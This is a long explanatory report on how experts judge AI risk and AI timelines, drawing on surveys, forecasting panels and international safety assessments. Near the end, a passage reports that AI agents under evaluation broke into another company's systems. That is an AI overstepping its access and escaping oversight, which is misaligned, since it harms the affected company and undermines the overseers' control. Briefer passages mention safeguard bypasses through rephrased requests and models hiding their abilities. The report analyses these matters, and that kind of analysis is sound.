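Several researchers invited to take part in the AI Impacts survey have criticised it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected that some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts.

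That second objection applies to only one of the four extinction questions, the general one about long-run outcomes. The other three produced higher probabilities without asking people to assume that such machines will exist, so removing the assumption would not eliminate the worrying answers.

Asking about extinction may have made people take it more seriously, and this is harder to rule out. AI Impacts replies that half of the participants answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That order would make extinction seem less like the survey's main subject, but people asked about it may still infer that other experts consider it plausible. The UCL survey avoided this problem by letting researchers name their own worries.

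Dietterich's refusal also raises the possibility that sceptics left when they saw the questions. The survey was opened by 492 people who left without answering anything. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability of 0%, about 49% of the enlarged group would still have given at least 5%, so the median would fall only slightly below 5%. The far larger number who never opened the survey could differ from respondents in unmeasured ways, but most had little reason to know it would ask about extinction.

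Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This limits how well the survey represents AI researchers as a whole, because it covers only people who publish at six mostly technical venues. Mitchell also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. They were, but highly cited authors gave similar answers, so this matters less.

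Other critics objected that some of AI Impacts' funders support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. Grace replies that much of the funding went on paying participants, which was meant to reduce bias. Surveys led by other researchers are better evidence of whether the funding skewed the results. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which 524 machine-learning researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In another, from 2022, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Serious concern therefore also appears in surveys that AI Impacts didn't run, although the 2019 result suggests that AI Impacts' figure of 5% could be somewhat high.

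The most damaging criticism concerns the quality of the answers. Dietterich doubts that most participants analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. People who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. That is evidence against the charge that activists skewed the survey, but it also supports Dietterich's doubt, because people who can't remember considering the question haven't based their estimates on much analysis.

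The median answer was higher, at 9%, among respondents who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal. Thinking about it may have led them to see more danger, or people who already saw more danger may have been more likely to think about it.

AI Impacts does not claim that the forecasts are reliable. Grace argues that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that the survey disproves this. It does, but it is much weaker evidence that the true risk is near 5%, and it gives policymakers little idea of which dangers to prevent.

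### How the choice of experts changes the answer

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, polled attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

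The closest comparison is AI Impacts' question about the next 100 years, for which AI researchers' median estimate in 2023 was 5%. The lowest estimate from any of the 59 leaders was also 5%.

AI progressed between the two surveys and their wording differed, which may explain some of the difference. But most of it is probably due to selection. People who think AI could end humanity have a strong reason to make preventing it their career, while those who think the danger is remote usually work on something else. The poll therefore shows what leading members of one community believe, and their agreement is not independent confirmation of the risk. Their views still deserve consideration, because they have studied the arguments more closely than most researchers.

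The leaders also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived.

Selection can have an even larger effect on a general audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which people attending an event on existential risk at Harvard University answered a version of AI Impacts' general extinction question before it began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers, and their median fell in the 40–60% range. People who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, even of Harvard. But selection was not the only difference, because the organisers had also changed the question slightly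 and offered ranges of probability to choose from.

Selection bias affects every group of experts, including AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to work on it.

### A lower bar for catastrophe

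Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is can depend as much on the threshold for "catastrophe" as on which experts are asked. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk how much harm each of 24 risks would cause over the five years to 2030. The specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy.

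On average, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks each at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments added no further safeguards. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. It was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the concentration of power and 12.8% for false information.

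These percentages are higher than AI Impacts' 5% even though they cover only five years, but the two studies describe very different events. One million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and the financial threshold requires no deaths. The researchers raised that threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. In forecasting tournaments with much higher death thresholds, about 800 million in one case, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

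Saeri and colleagues also report means rather than medians. On AI Impacts' general extinction question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. The Delphi study's 21.5% and AI Impacts' 5% are therefore not directly comparable, because they use different thresholds, periods and kinds of average.

The 18 risks also can't be combined into one overall probability, because they overlap and are likely to occur together. An attack with a biological weapon that AI had helped to design could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between companies could make several of the risks worse at once. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>). Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability that some catastrophe will occur.

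The specialists expected safeguards to help. In a second scenario, in which companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the probability for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the probability for competition between AI developers or states fell from 16.6% to 7%. Five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The description of these efforts was deliberately brief, so the specialists may have imagined very different policies.

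The choice of participants probably raised these estimates as well. The study recruited people who work on AI's harms, some of whom had nominated themselves, and each person gave probabilities only for the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. These specialists mostly expected "substantial" harm, but even after three rounds of sharing their reasons, they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical precedent, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

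### Why 3% and 38% can both be true

Only 3% of researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their main worry, while at least 38% in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more. These results are compatible because a researcher can think such an outcome is that likely and still worry more about something else.

A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction might well name disinformation as their biggest worry if they are certain that AI is already spreading it. They would then count towards AI Impacts' 38% but not UCL's 3%.

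The same pattern appears within the AI Impacts survey. When researchers rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. Asked about the problem of AI doing exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

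People also disagree about priorities. Saeri and colleagues asked specialists to choose three top concerns instead of one, and even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 27% of lists. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th among these concerns but 20th in the severity ratings, so people evidently consider more than severity when they decide what worries them.

The two surveys also referred to different periods. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that its team wanted to learn how researchers see risk now, and did not treat their answers as predictions. AI Impacts asked about the future, mostly without a deadline, and for the question that produced the 38%, it told people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. A question about priorities is not enough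 to support the UCL team's answer to its title question, "Our survey suggests not".

Even so, surprisingly few put extinction first. Someone who truly believed it had a 10% chance of happening, and who judged dangers by their likelihood and harm, would find it hard to rank disinformation higher. Some researchers may care more about harms that are already happening or problems they can do something about. Others may have given a probability without taking it very seriously, which would fit the 5% median among people who had hardly considered the subject.

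AI Impacts asked roughly half of its participants for both probabilities and levels of concern, and has released the anonymised answers. Other researchers could check whether the people who put the probability of extinction at 10% or more also thought that a catastrophe caused by an AI's badly set goals deserved extreme concern.

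## Do experts agree on how fast AI will advance?

AI experts disagree by decades about how fast AI will advance, and most of them have recently underestimated its progress. Their views on speed also affect many of their other views. Someone who thinks AI will need several decades to match people at most work can expect time to notice mistakes, test safety methods, pass laws and retrain workers, while someone who expects this within two years can't. Two people could therefore agree about everything that might go wrong and still disagree about how urgent action is.

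Many of forecasters' other predictions depend on how fast they are asked to assume AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports predictions that experts made in June and July 2026 about AI's benefits under both slow and rapid progress. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. The forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Speed made little difference to how satisfied the experts expected people to be with their lives.

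### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Those forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Its first 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also asks the panel's superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public the same questions. It reweights the public's answers to match the American population.

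Panelists receive a survey each month. For most quantities, they give a middle forecast, a low one they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high one they think has a 25% chance of being too low. For example, the median expert's middle forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the low forecast was 9%. Panelists also explain their reasoning in writing. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

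The three groups' median forecasts differ, but not always in the same direction:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040 from drugs found with AI | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

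In the first three surveys, the public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of the forecasts that the institute could compare. Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of experts in 69% of forecasts, and superforecasters expected less progress in 26%.

Experts differ far more from each other than these medians suggest. A quarter gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. (The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical questions, only one of which had been solved.) Experts' forecasts also overlap a lot with the public's. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public.

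An expert's field explains little of this spread. Of 408 comparisons between the panel's four types of expert, only 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. This gives little support to the common assumption that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are optimistic.

The panel did differ clearly from the heads of AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That year, the median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to be 2% higher in 2030 than in 2025.

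### When the panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and used the demanding definition quoted earlier. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance overall, but their 50% date was 2047.

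The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the result. An expert with exactly the median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s. These dates also depend on how the question is worded, which accounted for the gap between 2047 and 2116 in the AI Impacts survey.

The panel has raised its forecasts of AI's impact since its first survey. It rates impact on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between those groups halved. The public's average rose only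 from 7.18 to 7.25, falling further behind the experts'.

But after nine months of the same news, 15% of the experts and superforecasters had raised their forecasts by more than one level, while 11% had lowered theirs by more than one level.

### A predicted share mistaken for a probability

The institute initially misreported one of the panel's results. Its launch report in November 2025 stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks and outcompete any human software engineer. The 23% was actually the average expert's prediction of the share of panelists who would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of AI progress.

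The chance an expert gives rapid progress can be very different from the share of panelists the expert expects to choose "rapid", as the online writer titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That expert should predict a 36% share (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid. That expert would answer 23% despite giving rapid progress a 0% chance.

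The institute corrected the wording later that month. The question was more than three pages long because it described each scenario in detail. At least one superforecaster admitted answering it as if it asked for a probability, and even with the correction, nobody can now tell how many others did the same.

The institute had a good reason for asking about votes: people may dispute in 2030 which scenario came true, but the institute will be able to score the forecasts by counting how many panelists chose each one. titotal accepts this and suggests asking for both the probability and the vote. The error affected one question out of 18 and doesn't undermine the panel's other results. A milder form of the problem affects the 2050 date for AGI, because panelists who think their colleagues will be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than the one when they expect it to arrive.

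### Forecasts against outcomes

Most of the panel's forecasts concern years that have not arrived, but some have already turned out too low.

| What experts forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
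| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

The programming result is the least precise of these. The 33% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* is the score OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got on one quarter's set of problems. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the total solved by any AI by only two. Still, the median expert had not expected a score of 33% for another five years.

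The mathematics results are harder to dismiss. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened, and noted that AI researchers in the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey had expected a feat like solving a Millennium problem in about 2054. A single early success doesn't prove that a forecast of 60% by 2040 was wrong, but it counts heavily against the forecasts of the quarter of LEAP experts who gave less than 30%. Todd, a LEAP panelist who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

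Todd gives two reasons for having expected too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Other panelists may have made a similar mistake about software tasks. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest task that AI could reliably complete took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that length to more than double by the end of the year but not to reach eight hours until 2030, even though that would require only slightly more than one further doubling.

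Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Company leaders instead expected progress too soon. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18.

People who expected rapid progress from the start have a better record on test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a maths test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about one programming test, forecasting 88% when the best score was 80.9%, and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test. They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue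 of three leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

Respondents who expected AGI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about what those scores mean, so we cannot decide whose AGI date to believe from how well they predict benchmarks.

### Is scaling enough?

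One of the best-known sceptical results comes from a 2025 survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI.

Progress since then has weakened the case for that view without refuting it. Todd argues that four sources of progress have continued to work: training on more data, learning by trial and error, giving models more time to think, and software that lets them act as agents. Whether that counts as scaling "current approaches" depends on how different a method has to be before it is new. The question also gave no date, so someone could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2030 if they thought researchers would soon find a better method. The 76% therefore reflects what researchers thought in 2025 about one route to AGI, and is weak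 evidence of how soon they expected AGI to arrive.

Academic opinion seems to have shifted since. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes that academics are still a bit more cautious than others about predicting the future, but that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do for a long time. This is one researcher's impression, and only repeating the AAAI question would show how many people have changed their minds.

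### AI that does AI research

Much of the disagreement about speed concerns what happens when AI can do AI research. A system could help design a better one, which could then design a better one still. In an "intelligence explosion", this cycle becomes self-sustaining and progress accelerates sharply.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked for leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

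Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. But in 16 interviews, researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing power or data might run short, or AI might produce plenty of ideas without being able to tell which were worth pursuing.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Participants offered several explanations:

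- Company researchers had watched successive models overcome supposed limits, and their managers encouraged them to discuss the subject.
- Academics worked in a culture that rewards criticism, and some thought that talking about an intelligence explosion could harm their reputations.
- People who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to join the companies.
- Companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do.

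Outsiders should give company researchers' forecasts extra weight if those researchers are more confident because they have seen more evidence, but not if the cause is selection or money. The interviews can't show which explanation is right. Progress in mathematics and programming since then supports the company researchers' forecasts of near-term capabilities, but it doesn't settle whether growth would become explosive.

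The 20 out of 25 is also not an estimate of how many AI researchers hold that view, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and some participants recommended others. The academics did not all agree either. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

This divide is consistent with LEAP's finding that different types of expert make similar forecasts. LEAP compared broad fields, and only about a quarter of its industry members worked for leading AI companies. Most of its questions were also about what AI would do by a certain year, whereas the interviewers asked whether AI progress would lead to still faster progress.

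### Have recent results narrowed the range?

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

This changed the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts were only slightly earlier than before. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. Their models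 had assigned a very low probability to an acceleration as large as METR's estimate implied.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but argued that people were changing their forecasts too much. Anthropic may also have sped up by running more experiments on more computers. Even if AI can automate AI research, that research may not produce systems that excel at everything else, because this could require data from the outside world that takes time to collect.

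Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls that some analysts used to explain the acceleration. In those polls, Anthropic researchers reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the typical answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because OpenAI asked them to compare its AI with an older model rather than with no AI.

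Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who disagreed mainly over whether better software alone, running on a fixed stock of computers, could keep accelerating AI research until it produced years of progress in months. Erdil thinks there is not enough evidence to be confident that it could.

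| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% by 2100, with a middle date of 2050 if it happens |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
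| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The dates 2027, 2040 and 2050 are for different events. An AI could replace the best AI researchers years before machines automated all work, and LEAP's AGI must also be on sale at a limited price. On the one event that both Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast, they differ by 30 percentage points or more. This is a real disagreement, but a smaller one than the 13-year gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests.

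Recent results have mostly moved forecasts earlier, but there is limited evidence that they have narrowed the range. LEAP's superforecasters moved closer to its experts. Erdil's forecast of 2040 is probably earlier than Erdil once thought, since Epoch AI had previously described Erdil as expecting a wait of several decades. But the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier too, so the overall range may not have narrowed. LEAP's forecast of 2050 also predates the Millennium problem result and METR's report, so it can't show how the wider group of experts responded to them.

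Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed. Both thought that even a 20% chance of superhuman AI before 2029 was high enough that society needed a plan for it.

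## What do scientific assessments say is already agreed?

Experts whose forecasts for AGI's arrival differ by decades agree much more about existing AI. The main scientific assessments treat it as settled that AI has improved rapidly at mathematics and programming, that criminals already misuse it, and that neither safeguards nor safety tests are fully reliable. They leave open how fast AI will progress and how likely the most severe harms are.

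### How the International AI Safety Report is produced

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. An interim version came out in 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, chairs the project.

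A team of more than 30 people wrote the latest edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The United Nations (UN), the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 29 countries each nominated one member of that panel (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The countries included China but not the United States. The nominees could criticise a passage but not block it, because the writers had full discretion over the content.

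The contributors hold very different views. The senior advisers include Hinton, but also Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey, and Narayanan, who thinks governments should disregard probabilities of extinction. Narayanan's co-author Kapoor was in the writing group, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reviewed the text informally. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor or any government that supported it.

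So it matters how the writers record dissent. When the interim version came out in 2024, the UK government said it highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* described disagreement over what AI could already do, how it might develop and how likely extreme risks were. The executive summary of the 2026 edition often calls questions uncertain but mentions disagreement between experts only once, about jobs. It doesn't say who holds each view or how many do.

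### What the 2026 edition treats as established

Bengio and colleagues signal their confidence through their wording, some of which appears in quotation marks below.

| Subject | Established | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI agents "can now reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour | Whether progress to 2030 will slow, continue or "accelerate dramatically" |
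| Fraud and abuse | The use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is "well-documented" | How common it is, because systematic data "remains limited" |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing | Real-world use is "not yet widespread" but "may increase" |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and groups linked to states "are actively using" AI | Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more |
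| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far the need for physical materials still holds people back |
| Reliability | Current techniques don't reduce failures enough for "many high-stakes settings" | Whether developers will overcome today's shortcomings |
| Loss of control | Current systems "lack the capabilities" to escape human control with no clear way back | Whether tests would reveal dangerous capabilities before release |
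| Safeguards | Users can sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps | Which incidents safeguards will fail to prevent |

Most of the established claims describe things people have observed or tested, while most of the uncertain ones concern amounts or the future. For example, in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. That decision is established, but it does not show that a novice could succeed.

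Employment is the disputed subject. Bengio and colleagues expect AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". Some economists think new jobs will replace those lost, while others think employment and wages could fall significantly. Early evidence showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

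Some of these findings soon went out of date because the edition covers only evidence published before December 2025. By May 2026, AI could reliably complete software tasks that took people about three hours, up from the half an hour given in the edition. The statement about loss of control was also called into question within months.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, and its members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, released in July 2026, covers seven areas, including human rights, child safety and the environment. According to the panel (2026), the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", but no member has to endorse every point.

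On safety, the panel reached conclusions similar to those of the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel found that AI is advancing faster than people can measure or govern it, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. This is not independent confirmation, because Bengio leads or co-leads both projects, at least two other members of the panel advised on the report, and the panel cites it repeatedly.

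The panel lists questions that science cannot yet answer confidently, including whether time saved on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, how much AI helps people outside governments to create pandemics, and whether existing rules for AI work. On jobs, it cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing almost no effect. It also cites a forecasting study in which experts disagreed widely about economic growth even when they assumed the same progress in AI. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would respond.

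Even the co-chairs stressed different dangers when they presented the text. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio warning that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa warned that humanity would miss out on AI's benefits if it stayed on its current path, because the forces driving the technology will not deliver them.

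In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single subject, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems over the summer. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced its conclusion that the incident combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: an unintended goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

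The two groups define loss of control differently, so this does not necessarily contradict the February finding that current systems could not cause it. Bengio and colleagues mean that nobody has control and there is no clear path to regaining it, while the panel means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. People did stop the agents in this incident, so it does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, but it is evidence of the problem the panel describes. The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat that uncertainty as reassuring.

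Critics accepted that the break-in happened but disputed what it showed. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of company oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model, and so gave too little attention to corporate liability. The panel had named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, so the two sides disagree more about which cause matters most than about the facts. That choice affects whether the policy response should be research into training models or penalties for careless companies.

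### Agreeing on what to study

Experts can often agree on what research is needed even when they disagree about what the problem is. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out three kinds of work: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also seeks to identify research that rival companies and countries would all gain from sharing.

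Experts can agree on such a list more easily than on the size of a risk. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 30%. They could not both sign a statement that the chance is 10%, but both may want a test that reveals whether a model is hiding its abilities. The first expects a reassuring result and the second an alarming one, so the test would help to show who is closer to the truth.

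A research agenda can also include everyone's preferred topics if nobody has to divide a budget among them. Most researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted more safety research, but they did not generally rate a central safety problem above other problems in the field. The *Singapore Consensus* is therefore good evidence that people with different views think these questions deserve answers, but weak evidence of how worried they are.

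### What two opposing camps agreed on

The clearest test of common ground came from two groups known for disagreeing. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Some of them met at a two-day workshop in July 2025 and tried, but failed, to find something about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint text, which the others rewrote until they thought it represented their views.

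Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in late 2025, lists 11 shared claims. Several depend on "strong AGI", which the authors define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply.

| Shared claim | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists | The *AI 2027* authors think it may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
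| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | The *AI 2027* authors think it will probably arrive by then, while Kapoor and Narayanan think that building it would require slow feedback from real-world use |
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not exist before then | The *AI 2027* authors expect developers to fix such failures, probably within ten years, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to take much longer |
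| AI will be at least as important as the internet | The *AI 2027* authors expect it to become more important than any earlier technology |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Kapoor and Narayanan think other controls will help to manage AI, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail against superhuman systems |
| Today's AI should not control critical systems | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, after rigorous evidence of safety |
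| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | They disagree about whether AI that improves itself could cause an intelligence explosion |

The other three claims are that AI companies should be open to outside scrutiny, that governments need more technical expertise, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

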